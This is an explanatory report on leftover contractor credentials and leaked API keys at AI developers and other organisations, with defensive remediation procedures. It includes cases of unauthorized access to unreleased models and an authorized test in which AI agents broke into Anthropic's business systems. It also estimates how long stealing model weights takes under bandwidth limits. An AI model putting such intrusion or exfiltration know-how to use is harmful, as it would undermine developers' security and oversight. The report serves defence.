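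In the most recent large scan, which covered all of public GitHub, GitGuardian found more than 130,000 leaked Hugging Face keys in 2025, about as many as the year before. That count isn't comparable with Lasso's 1,681, because Lasso counted only tokens that still worked when it tested them. The steady total is mildly encouraging, since the number of active developers on public GitHub grew by a third over the same year. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys more than doubled, perhaps because more teams now train or test their own models.

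## Exposed keys and contractor logins at AI developers

A key for an AI developer's own service can leak as easily as one for a model hub, and it may give access to unreleased models. The best-documented cases involve current workers. These cases show what a former contractor's credential could expose, but not how often developers leave such credentials active.

### The two xAI keys

An employee of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a private API key in a GitHub repository. GitGuardian sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). xAI told GitGuardian to report the leak through its bug bounty programme. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub.

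Anyone who copied the key could send requests to xAI's models as if they were that employee. GitGuardian found that the key worked with at least 60 private or fine-tuned models (those given extra training on particular material). They included an unreleased version of Grok and others apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who first publicised the leak, saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data. But he pointed out that the answers from a model trained on private data may reveal details of a company's internal work.

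GitGuardian warned only the employee, and the key kept working for at least 59 days after the warning. The outcome could easily be worse with a contractor's key. The warning might arrive at a private address months after the contract ended. A former contractor who wanted to help could no longer log in to revoke the key and would have to find someone at the client to do it.

On 13 July 2025, a software developer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting body, leaked a second xAI key by uploading a script containing it to GitHub. The key worked with at least 52 models, including the latest version of Grok, according to Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk*. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reports that the key disappeared from GitHub soon after the developer received a warning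 by email, but still worked the next day.

It is unclear when xAI revoked either key. The employee's key worked until at least 30 April and the DOGE developer's until at least 14 July, but the reports mention only the removals from GitHub, which did not disable the keys.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could secure their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

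One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. If this account is right, the worker's login could probably open more models than the job required, and only an unpublished address kept the group from Mythos Preview.

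Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that they had used the model. They reportedly avoided using it for cyberattacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, notes that they still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

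The worker was "currently employed" at the contractor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg. Some online summaries refer instead to old credentials that still worked, which would make this a case of leftover access, but the evidence for that is weaker. Closing departed workers' accounts on time would not have kept the group out, though limiting each contractor's login to the models needed for the work might have.

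Anthropic published a possible follow-up in August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. After an outside tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

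The month and the model match Bloomberg's story, but other details differ. Bloomberg's source described one worker at a model-evaluation firm and a guessed address, whereas Anthropic described several workers at labelling firms and a stolen key. These could be partial accounts of one incident or accounts of two separate incidents. The contractors had not left their jobs in either account.

### How much work contractors do, and how it ends

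Some contractors at AI developers are data labellers, who write example answers or choose the better of two model answers. Others are evaluators, who measure what a model can do, or red-teamers, who try to make it misbehave. All of them need to use models, often before release.

The Risk Report indicates roughly how many conversations contractors have with Anthropic's models. Anthropic discovered that it had not been running its usual filters against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The gap covered 133 million conversations and, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lasted eleven months. If the conversations were spread evenly, contractors held about 400,000 a day. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms when it assessed its risks in February, and it has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very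 low" to "low".

Contract work can also end suddenly for hundreds of people. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of the team that labelled data for Grok. xAI told them they would lose access to its systems that day but would be paid until their contracts ended or until 30 November. It is unclear how many were contractors rather than employees. Cutting off access before pay stops is sensible, because accounts would otherwise stay open for weeks.

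The same month, WIRED reported that more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products had lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts. Google replied that they worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, or for its subcontractors. News of a departure may therefore have to pass through two other companies before it reaches Google. A mass dismissal attracts attention, but when a project runs out of tasks, even the worker may not know whether the job has ended.

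High turnover makes even a small error rate matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a labelling firm has 1,000 workers who stay for three months on average. About 4,000 people leave each year, and if one departure in a hundred leaves a working login, the firm adds 40 leftover logins a year. A developer may use several such firms at once.

The closest reported case to leftover access involves Scale AI, which organises data labelling for several AI developers. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale kept instructions for clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some workers said they could still read the documents for projects they had finished, and that these sometimes contained new requests from the client about training its model. The workers may still have been doing other projects for Scale, but closing their accounts would not have ended their access,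 because the documents did not require one. Scale later said it had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems.

### What a former contractor could do with a model

Many contractors can use a model but cannot access the systems that store its weights. A former labeller whose login still works could use the model for free or show an unreleased version to a competitor. The model's answers do not contain its weights, but someone could train another model to imitate those answers. This method, called distillation, usually takes a great many answers, and a sudden rise in requests may alert the developer.

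A stolen evaluator's key can be more dangerous than a stolen customer's key for the same model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that evaluators who test cyber skills, and some early-access partners, use versions with reduced safeguards. This lets them measure what the model can do, but someone who steals the key could get help that the public version would refuse.

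In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of security practices. These include keeping API keys outside the environment where the model runs its tests, and monitoring the model's actions so that a run can end if it exceeds the agreed limits. The practices are meant to contain the model, but keeping the key elsewhere also avoids leaving a copy on a test machine that someone later forgets to wipe.

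The published practices don't cover what happens to a partner's key when the work ends, though Anthropic may deal with that in its contracts. A key that expires at the end of each evaluation would be a simple safeguard. For a longer project, the developer could issue a new key each month to the people still working on it.

Some outside evaluators have much broader access. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. When these reviewers leave, they may need an employee's full departure checklist, covering documents and tokens as well as the central account. As with agency staff, the developer depends on the reviewer's organisation to report the departure.

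### Business data and the Cathedral test

A former contractor's login may also give access to the ordinary software an AI developer uses for sales, hiring or IT support. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had used flaws in such software to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents worked under Anthropic's programme for outside security testing and did not use a departed contractor's access. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists what Cathedral reported reaching, including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

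Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, the company also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic had cut off the access that day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum and that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced companies.

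Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix.

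Chat messages deserve particular care because people paste keys into them. A recruiter on a three-month contract might have no access to code but belong to a chat channel where an engineer once posted a password. If the recruiter's chat account stays open, whoever controls it can search for that message years later.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

Contract engineers may hold credentials that give wider access, such as the code-hosting tokens and cloud keys of the engineer in the invented example. These could expose training code and, in some cases, model weights, which a thief could run without the developer's filters or monitoring.

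Weights are large, which gives the developer some protection. The time needed to copy them is

t = S / b

where S is the size of the file in bits and b is the speed of the connection in bits per second. Take an invented model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each, so that S is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief needs 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes a little over nine days, and the security team has much longer to notice.

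Leftover access weakens this protection because it gives a thief more time. Someone with a credential that works for 90 days could copy the whole file at about one megabit per second, a tenth of the limit, and the traffic would be harder to tell from ordinary work. A speed limit therefore works best when each account also has an end date and an alarm on the total amount of data it sends out.

### What developers publish about limiting access

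In June 2024, OpenAI described its protections in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. The company used Microsoft's Entra ID to verify users' identities and an internal service called AccessManager to control what they could access. More than one person had to approve access to storage holding sensitive model weights, and permissions for sensitive resources could expire after a set time. OpenAI also restricted which internet addresses its research systems could contact. The description is more than two years old, so the details may have changed.

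Suppose two managers at a developer with these rules approve a contractor's access to a set of weights for 30 days. If the contractor leaves on the second day and nobody closes the account, the permission lasts another 28 days instead of indefinitely. Requiring two approvals doesn't shorten that period, because both managers approved the access before the contractor left. It helps at renewal, when either manager may remember that the contractor has gone.

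In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard called AI Safety Level 3. The standard comprised more than 100 measures, including limits on outgoing traffic and two-person authorisation for access to model weights. It was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a voluntary framework that the company has since revised several times. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, so the 2025 measures may not match the current rules.

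In August 2026, Anthropic reported that since April it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access stays on whether or not it is needed, and is the kind most likely to outlast a contract. Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, retired some shared internal services, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

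Anthropic did not publish how many accounts had standing access before or after the change, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the reduction. Including automated accounts still matters, because they are the least likely to be closed when a contractor leaves. Blocking outgoing traffic by default also helps against a leftover SSH key, since a thief who uses one to get into a server still has to find a permitted route to send the data out.

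### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known framework for judging such protections. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues describe 38 ways to steal weights and propose five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources |
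|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

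One group of attacks in RAND's report consists of compromising existing credentials, which is easier when a contractor's credential has been left active. A lone hacker with $10,000 would normally belong at level 2, but one who buys a former engineer's working cloud key starts with an insider's access, which RAND places at level 3. A developer that has prepared only for outsiders may then be less secure than its level suggests.

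RAND recommended keeping all copies of the model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to the weights. Both steps make departures easier to handle. An administrator can check a list of 20 people who use one system against the current staff in a few minutes, but is much more likely to miss a contractor who left in the spring when 500 people have access and copies sit in several storage accounts.

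The levels concern the theft of weights, so a developer could reach a high level and still leave other access open. Contractors at a labelling firm, for example, may use an unreleased model through a web page the firm runs, with logins the firm issues. A former labeller whose login still works can keep using the model, even though the weights never leave the developer's systems.

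## How common leftover access is and how long it lasts

Published figures for the share of departed workers who keep some access range from about 1 per cent to 89 per cent. The surveys and audits behind them counted different things, and most covered employees, so none applies directly to contractors.

### What departed workers report

In September 2026, Sagiss, a US IT services company, surveyed more than 1,000 US adults who had left a job in the previous five years. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Is offboarding an HR or IT responsibility?* (2026), 79 per cent said they had kept access to work accounts after their last day. Sixty-four per cent said they could still reach company information such as customer records or financial systems. Thirty per cent said their access lasted more than a month, and 12 per cent believed they still had it.

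The 79 per cent includes anyone with at least one account that still worked, so someone whose mailbox closed the next morning counts the same as someone who could open the finance system for a year. The figures on duration are more useful, but they depend on memories up to five years old, and a person who never tries an old login can only guess whether it works. Sagiss also has a commercial interest in a high number.

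Eighty-two per cent of people who had left companies with fewer than 250 employees reported leftover access, compared with 70 per cent of those who had left organisations with more than 1,000. Alina Maria Dulipovici, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian HR Reporter that large companies are more likely to have a formal process but also have more systems where they can miss an account.

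Two months later, a survey by another vendor, Augmentt, produced a much lower figure. *Former workers' lingering workplace access leaves employers at risk* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 44 per cent of 1,007 people who had left a job in the past three years said they could still get into company systems afterwards. Among those who kept access, 31 per cent said the login worked for one to four weeks, 3 per cent said it worked for more than a year and 13 per cent said it still worked. That last group is about 6 per cent of everyone Augmentt surveyed. If Sagiss's 12 per cent is also a share of all its respondents, the two companies' figures differ by a factor of about two on both measures.

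The shorter look-back period may explain part of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more, since "any account" covers things that "company systems" does not. In each survey, a minority of leavers kept access for months. Augmentt also found that 64 per cent of those with lingering access had never told their employer, so a client can't count on hearing about it from the contractor. Sixteen per cent could still open a work account with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

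The World Economic Forum's *The data security threat from former employees* (2014) reported that 89 per cent of those surveyed had kept access to at least one application, such as Salesforce or email, and 45 per cent had kept access to confidential data. Malaysia SME attributes the same two percentages to a recent study by KnowBe4, a security training company. Two separate surveys would be unlikely to match so exactly, so these are probably the 2014 figures.

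### What managers and auditors report

Surveys of managers can also be misread as measuring the share of former employees who still have access. CloudEagle, a software company, surveyed 1,000 heads of IT and security, and 48 per cent admitted that former staff still had access, according to TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise*. CloudEagle's own announcement, *48% of Former Employees Still Have SaaS Access Months After Leaving* (2026), presented this figure as a share of former employees.

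The share of organisations with leftover access can be far larger than the share of leavers who keep it. Suppose 200 people left each of the 1,000 organisations, and 480 organisations each failed to remove exactly one leaver's access. Then 48 per cent of the managers would truthfully say that a former worker still had access, but only 480 of the 200,000 leavers would have it, or about one in 400.

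In 2008 Symark, which sold identity management software, commissioned a survey of 850 executives and staff in security, IT and personnel. About 30 per cent of respondents said it took more than three days to close an account after an employee or contractor left, and 12 per cent said it took more than a month, eWEEK reported. Twenty-seven per cent said their organisation had more than 20 orphaned accounts. The survey predates most of the web tools and tokens that contractors now collect.

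TIGTA auditors checked accounts directly and found that 15 former IRS contractors still had network access, about 1 per cent of those they could check. When they rechecked 13 of the 15 four months later, two still had access.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

Several research teams have tested keys and passwords that leaked in public, which gives better evidence of how long access lasts than people's recollections do. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public GitHub code and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. These percentages exclude secrets that had already stopped working when GitGuardian found them and the many that it cannot test.

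Between the two tests, roughly 9 per cent of the surviving credentials stopped working. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the rest to stop working. Secrets from more recent leaks stopped working faster at first. GitGuardian found that 66 per cent of secrets leaked in 2023 still worked, compared with 70 per cent for 2024 and 77 per cent for 2025. Almost a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working within about a year, while the older groups were shrinking slowly. People who revoke a leaked secret seem to do it early, and a secret that still works after a year may well work for several more.

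GitGuardian attributes this to the difficulty of replacing secrets that teams have copied into build systems, several repositories and machine images, and shared with vendors. People leave a key alone when they can't tell what depends on it, as they do with integrations that nobody owns.

These rates don't transfer directly to contractors. Public GitHub has many beginners. More than half of the developers active there in 2025 had made their first public contribution that year, and many of the surviving keys probably belong to abandoned hobby projects. On the other hand, GitGuardian emails people when it finds their secrets in public code, while no one sends such a warning about a key on a former contractor's laptop.

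Some of the leaks come from contract work. GitGuardian linked 1,834 serious leaks to developers at 13 consulting firms, five of which accounted for 72 per cent of the incidents. The leaks potentially affected 1,203 client companies. Developers often leaked the secrets through personal accounts, where they had tested something with a client's real credentials. A consulting firm can also keep a client's secrets in its own project files. In October 2025 thieves copied 570 gigabytes of data from a system used by the consulting arm of Red Hat, a software company. The data included reports on work for about 800 organisations, and the reports contained passwords, keys and network settings. A client can't delete such a report when the engagement ends, but it can replace the credentials.

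### What happens after a warning

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested how owners respond when told about an exposed key. They searched about 10 million websites for credentials that developers had left in the pages' code, and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including AWS, GitHub and OpenAI. They then emailed the affected organisations with the service, the page and the first characters of the key, and sent a reminder a week later.

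| | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks the owners had removed half the keys from view but disabled only about a quarter. By day 172, 56 per cent of the keys still worked. Some had also reappeared on the websites, probably because developers published them again by accident. (The two rows start from different totals, probably because three of the services blocked the researchers' checks.)

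The xAI key that worked for at least 59 days after a warning was therefore not unusual. About 30 per cent of the affected sites never got an email, so the response might have been better if every warning had arrived. Still, a stranger had found the key for these owners, an advantage that a client rarely has with leftover access.

Demir and colleagues also looked for the same keys in older copies of the websites and found that they had been public for 12 months on average. The true average lifetime could be longer or shorter. The researchers began with keys that worked in September 2025, so they missed any revoked earlier, which biases the average upward. But those keys hadn't reached the end of their lives, and the search went back only five years, which biases it downward.

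*Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (2023), an earlier study of "mini-apps", small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat, found almost no revocation. On a retest, the leaked secrets of 36,293 mini-apps still worked, 99.6 per cent of those tested. In a smaller group of 100, four developers had deleted the secret from their code without revoking it. One platform's developers are a narrow sample, but both studies found the same confusion between hiding a secret and disabling it.

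### How old cloud keys get

Datadog sells software for monitoring cloud systems and can see how old its customers' keys are. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of organisations, using data from September 2026.

| Provider | Share with a key more than three years old | Share of what | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 30% | Users with at least one active access key | 20% in 2023 |
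| Google Cloud | 29% | Enabled service accounts with at least one active key | About 17% in 2023 |
| Microsoft Entra ID | About 13% | Registered applications with an active secret | About 17% in 2024 |

All three percentages cover only accounts with a key, so the table doesn't show that 30 per cent of all AWS users have an old one. For an AWS user with several active keys, Datadog counted only the oldest. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring, and may look after their keys better or worse than other organisations.

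The share of AWS users with a key more than a year old has barely changed. It was 59 per cent in 2025 (Datadog, 2025), and the 2026 data imply about 57 per cent. Clients are therefore not getting much better at replacing keys every year, and the keys they leave in place are getting older.

A key's age doesn't reliably show whether it is leftover. A backup program may have used the same key properly since 2022, while a contractor who left last Friday may still have a key that is only three weeks old. But age does matter for copies, because every contractor who has copied the backup key since 2022 can still use it.

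### Estimating a client's leftovers

A client can make a rough estimate of its own with four numbers:

L = d × c × m × t

where L is the number of leftover credentials working at any one time, d is the number of contractors who leave each month, c is the number of credentials each one holds, m is the share that the client fails to disable and t is the average number of months for which each missed credential survives.

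Take a client that loses 40 contractors a month. Each holds 12 credentials, like the engineer in the invented example, the client misses one in ten, and the missed ones last nine months on average:

40 × 12 × 0.10 × 9 = 432

Each month adds 48 leftover accounts and credentials. Once old ones disappear as fast as new ones arrive, the total stays at nine months' worth, or 432.

| Change | Calculation | Leftovers |
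|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 12 × 0.10 × 9 | 432 |
| The client misses half as many | 40 × 12 × 0.05 × 9 | 216 |
| Missed credentials last 1.5 months | 40 × 12 × 0.10 × 1.5 | 72 |
| Both | 40 × 12 × 0.05 × 1.5 | 36 |

If a client searched for leftover credentials every three months and found them all, each would last 1.5 months on average, half the time between searches. A client that can't get better at removing access when contractors leave may therefore gain more by searching regularly for what it missed. A search that finds only some of the leftover credentials will help less, and it may miss the same ones each time.

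The model assumes steady departures and constant m and t. It also doesn't show how the leftover credentials are distributed. The 48 credentials the client misses each month could be all 12 from each of four people whose departure nobody reported, or about one from each of the 40 people who left. In the first case the client needs better reporting, and in the second it needs to find scattered keys and tokens.

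An average survival time can also mislead. Suppose 80 per cent of missed credentials last one month and the other 20 per cent last 41 months. The average is still nine months and the total number of working leftover credentials is still 432, but about 394 of them are long-lived. The GitGuardian data suggest that real secrets follow a somewhat similar pattern. A client that judged its performance by how quickly it fixed most of its mistakes would think it was doing well, but would overlook nearly all of the credentials that still worked.

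The client should know how many contractors leave, provided somebody reports the departures, and can estimate c by counting the credentials of a few of them. The other two inputs, m and t, are much less certain. Customs and Border Protection closed 15 per cent of departed contractors' accounts late, which is a reasonable guide to m for central accounts but not for tokens or shared passwords. For t, the surveys of leavers mostly suggest weeks or months, while the tests of leaked secrets suggest years. If t averaged four years, the first calculation would give 2,304 leftovers instead of 432.

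### How often anyone uses leftover access

Nobody appears to have measured how often former contractors, or thieves, use leftover contractor access. The closest evidence comes from surveys of employees about their own behaviour. In the 2014 survey, 49 per cent said they had logged in to a former employer's accounts after leaving. A 2025 survey of 1,200 full-time US workers by the website Password Manager has a similar result in its title, *4 in 10 workers hack former employer passwords for personal use*.

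Of those who had used a former employer's accounts, 53 per cent did it to save money and 36 per cent because they couldn't be bothered to set up their own. "Hack" is a strong word for this, which sounds more like borrowing a paid subscription than breaking into a company's systems. Only 2 per cent said they meant to disrupt the company, which would be about ten people if the four in ten is a share of everyone surveyed. People may be reluctant to admit to sabotage, even in an anonymous survey.

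Employers know even less about how often orphaned accounts are used. In the Symark survey, 15 per cent of respondents said that someone had used one to reach information at least once, and more than 38 per cent had no way to tell whether this had happened. A valid login leaves an ordinary log entry, which looks suspicious only if the client knows that the person has left.

There is no published rate of leftover access at AI developers either. Lasso and Wiz counted exposed keys whether or not their owners had left. Datadog's data cover organisations that use AI services in the cloud, where long-lived keys are common. Nearly half of those using Google's Gemini had one, and 97 per cent of those using Microsoft's Azure AI service had left its default keys switched on. A company that develops models may be stricter than its customers, but it may also have far more contractors coming and going.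 If its outsourcing firms told it who had left, it could calculate its own rate by checking which of those people's accounts and keys still work.

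## Finding leftover credentials and removing them

In reconciliation, administrators list every existing account and credential, then look for a current worker and a current purpose for each one. This can catch accounts and keys that don't carry a contractor's name, which a check against a list of departed contractors would miss.

### The reconciliation procedure

1. List everyone who works for the client today, including agency staff, with the end date of each contract.
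2. Export the accounts, keys, tokens and app permissions from every system, with the creator, creation date and last use where the system records them.
3. Match each item to a person on the list and to work that still needs it.
4. Flag every item that lacks either match.
5. Ask the likely owner about each flagged item, then disable it in a way that an administrator can reverse.
6. Watch for failures.
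7. Delete the item and keep a dated record of it.

Step 3 needs both matches because people can change roles without leaving. A contractor who has moved from the search team to the billing team is still on the list of workers, but nobody needs their key to the search database any more. The email comparison that Google Cloud describes checks only the person, so someone has to check the purpose separately.

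Disabling an item before deleting it makes mistakes easier to reverse. On AWS, an administrator can reactivate a deactivated access key, but nobody can recover a deleted one, according to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*. The wait in step 6 should be at least as long as the gap between runs of any job that might use the item. If a job sends invoices on the first of each month and someone disables its key on the second, nothing will fail for about four weeks.

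Accounts also hold files that somebody may want, so Google Cloud suggests transferring the files to a colleague before deleting the account. If the client wants to keep the account for a while, an administrator can suspend it and add "obsolete" and the date to its address, which frees the old address for someone else. *Procedure for Deleting Users*, from the US atmospheric research organisation UCAR, has administrators look for accounts with no entry in the central directory, archive each home folder for six months, remove the account from its groups and keep a dated list of what they removed.

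### Where matching fails

A contractor may appear on the list of workers under an agency email address and in a web tool under a personal one. Comparing the list with the tool's accounts then flags a current worker. If an administrator dismisses that flag as a known mismatch, they may overlook the account after the contractor leaves. The client can prevent most of this by recording every address and username when it first invites someone.

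Account names are also an unreliable way to identify owners. Illinois State University offers its departments an account review that tries to extract a person's university ID from the names of unregistered accounts, but it doesn't guarantee that this works because the campus has no common naming convention. It also warns that the review doesn't support service or vendor accounts and may automatically recommend deleting them. An administrator who followed every recommendation could delete the account that runs a department's backups.

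A service account doesn't correspond to a person, so the client has to record an owner for it and check that the owner still works for the client. A review that only checks whether the "owner" field is filled in will pass an account whose owner left last year. If a key has a name like "test" or "key2" that doesn't identify its owner, the activity logs may show who created it.

Reconciliation cannot find copies of credentials. The hypothetical engineer's cloud key passes both tests in step 3 because the nightly evaluations still use it, and only replacing the key makes the engineer's copy useless. Each departure therefore needs its own checklist as well as the regular search.

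### Finding systems that nobody listed

The procedure covers only the systems in step 2, and many contractors' accounts are on other systems. Expense records are a good place to start looking for these, because monthly card charges reveal web tools and rented servers that the IT department doesn't know about. They don't reveal free tools, or a server that a contractor billed as "computing costs".

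The identity provider's log shows which applications people reach through single sign-on, including some that aren't on any checklist. The log is also worth comparing with each application's own list of users, because someone who was active in the application last week but doesn't appear in the log must have another way in, such as a local password or a token.

Secret scanners search text for strings that look like keys and passwords. A key for an unfamiliar service is evidence that somebody has an account there. GitGuardian, which sells such a scanner, found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of internal code repositories and 5.6 per cent of public ones, so private code is the better place to search. About 28 per cent of the incidents it analysed arose entirely outside code, in chat and other office tools. The client's scanners also cannot reach the contractor's own laptop. A scanner can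 automatically test whether some kinds of key still work, but 46 per cent of the critical secrets were of kinds that GitGuardian could not test, such as ordinary passwords. The client has to treat those as live until someone checks.

### Jobs that run on a departed person's key

Finding a leftover key is often easier than getting permission to revoke it. As with integrations that nobody owns, the main reason for delay is that a running job may depend on the key.

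An automated job can come to depend on a contractor's credentials because the contractor followed ordinary setup instructions. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* explains how to copy models automatically from a code repository to the model hub by creating an access token and storing it in the repository's settings. A contractor who sets this up will probably use their own token, and the only sign that the job depends on them will then be a setting called "HF_TOKEN".

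A user of Pulumi, a service for setting up cloud systems from code, found such a token by accident. Some weeks after closing a departed colleague's account, the user's team noticed that the colleague had put a personal access token into a variable in the build system, the software that tests and publishes the team's code. When the user tried the token, Pulumi accepted the login and displayed the colleague's username. The user did not say whether the colleague was an employee or a contractor.

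According to the reply in the discussion, Pulumi attaches tokens to the person, so the login worked, but Pulumi would refuse any attempt to use the token in the organisation's account. A stolen token was therefore less dangerous to the team than the successful login suggested, but any job that relied on it would have stopped working for the organisation when the colleague lost access. Tokens from before June 2024 had no expiry date.

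Revoking keys without checking what uses them can do lasting damage. GitHub warns owners that after they revoke every member's credentials at once, restoring the original state "could take months of work". That warning is about emergency action across a whole enterprise, so it doesn't justify leaving one contractor's token active. GitHub also warns that its deletion of keys and tokens runs in the background and may delete credentials created after it started. This applies to smaller clean-ups too, so a team should create replacements only once the deletion has finished.

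### Moving the job before revoking the key

A job that relies on a contractor's personal key should be given a service account with a named owner and switched to that account's key. The personal key should be revoked only after checking that the job runs with the new one. The owner should be someone who can fix the job, and someone else should take over ownership when they leave.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes tests for AI agents, including an exact version of this task. A billing program's key has leaked, and the agent has to create a new key, switch every program that uses the old key to the new one, check each program and only then revoke the old key. The written instructions date from when only one program used the key, so an agent that relies on them will cut off the others. The grader inspects the cloud's records and marks the "no outage" criterion as failed if the agent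 revoked a key while a running program still held it.

The agent must also transfer the new key directly to where it belongs, without displaying or typing it. The same precaution makes sense when a departing contractor helps switch to the new key, because a contractor who pastes it into a settings file by hand may leave with a copy of it.

Two problems can leave a key replacement unfinished. AWS allows only two access keys per user, so if two already exist, an administrator has to delete one before creating another. The old key may also stay in use unnoticed. For example, if Anthropic's software finds both an ordinary API key and the newer, temporary kind, it uses the ordinary one, so a job can appear to have moved while still running on the old key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* recommends removing the old key from every place that supplies it, checking which credential the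 job now uses, and only then deleting the key.

Anthropic's *Authentication* distinguishes personal keys, which stop working when their owner leaves the organisation, from service account keys, which don't depend on any one person. Unlike a GitHub token, a personal key does not regain access if the client invites its owner back. An older type, the workspace key, keeps working after its creator leaves. Personal keys remove one kind of leftover access, but any shared job that runs on one breaks when the owner leaves, so Anthropic recommends service accounts for anything shared.

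### Workload identity federation

People can still copy a service account's permanent key. Workload identity federation replaces that key with a temporary credential, which a job receives after proving its identity. Anthropic made federation generally available for its models in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* describes a similar exchange for jobs that run outside Google.

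Suppose a client wants a test job on GitHub to use Anthropic's model Claude. An administrator first registers GitHub as an issuer of identity statements, creates a service account, and writes a rule that links the two. The rule might accept only jobs from the main branch of one repository. Each run then works like this:

1. GitHub gives the job a signed statement that names its repository and branch.
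2. The job sends the statement to Anthropic and specifies the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against GitHub's public keys and compares the repository and branch with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
5. The job sends this token with its requests, and repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

By default Anthropic accepts each statement only once, if the statement has a serial number, so a thief who copies one after the exchange can't use it again. The access token lasts for

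l = max(60, min(T, 2r))

seconds, where T is the lifetime set in the rule, normally 3,600 seconds, and r is the time left on the job's statement. If the statement has five minutes left, 2r is 600 seconds and the token lasts ten minutes.

A contractor who leaves has no permanent key to take from such a job, but they may still be able to run it. Posit's *Trusted publishing*, which explains a similar system for publishing data reports, warns that anyone who can change the authorised repository or run its jobs can publish. Removing the contractor from the repository is therefore still as important as before. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, also warns that a weakness in an authorised job can be as bad as a stolen credential.

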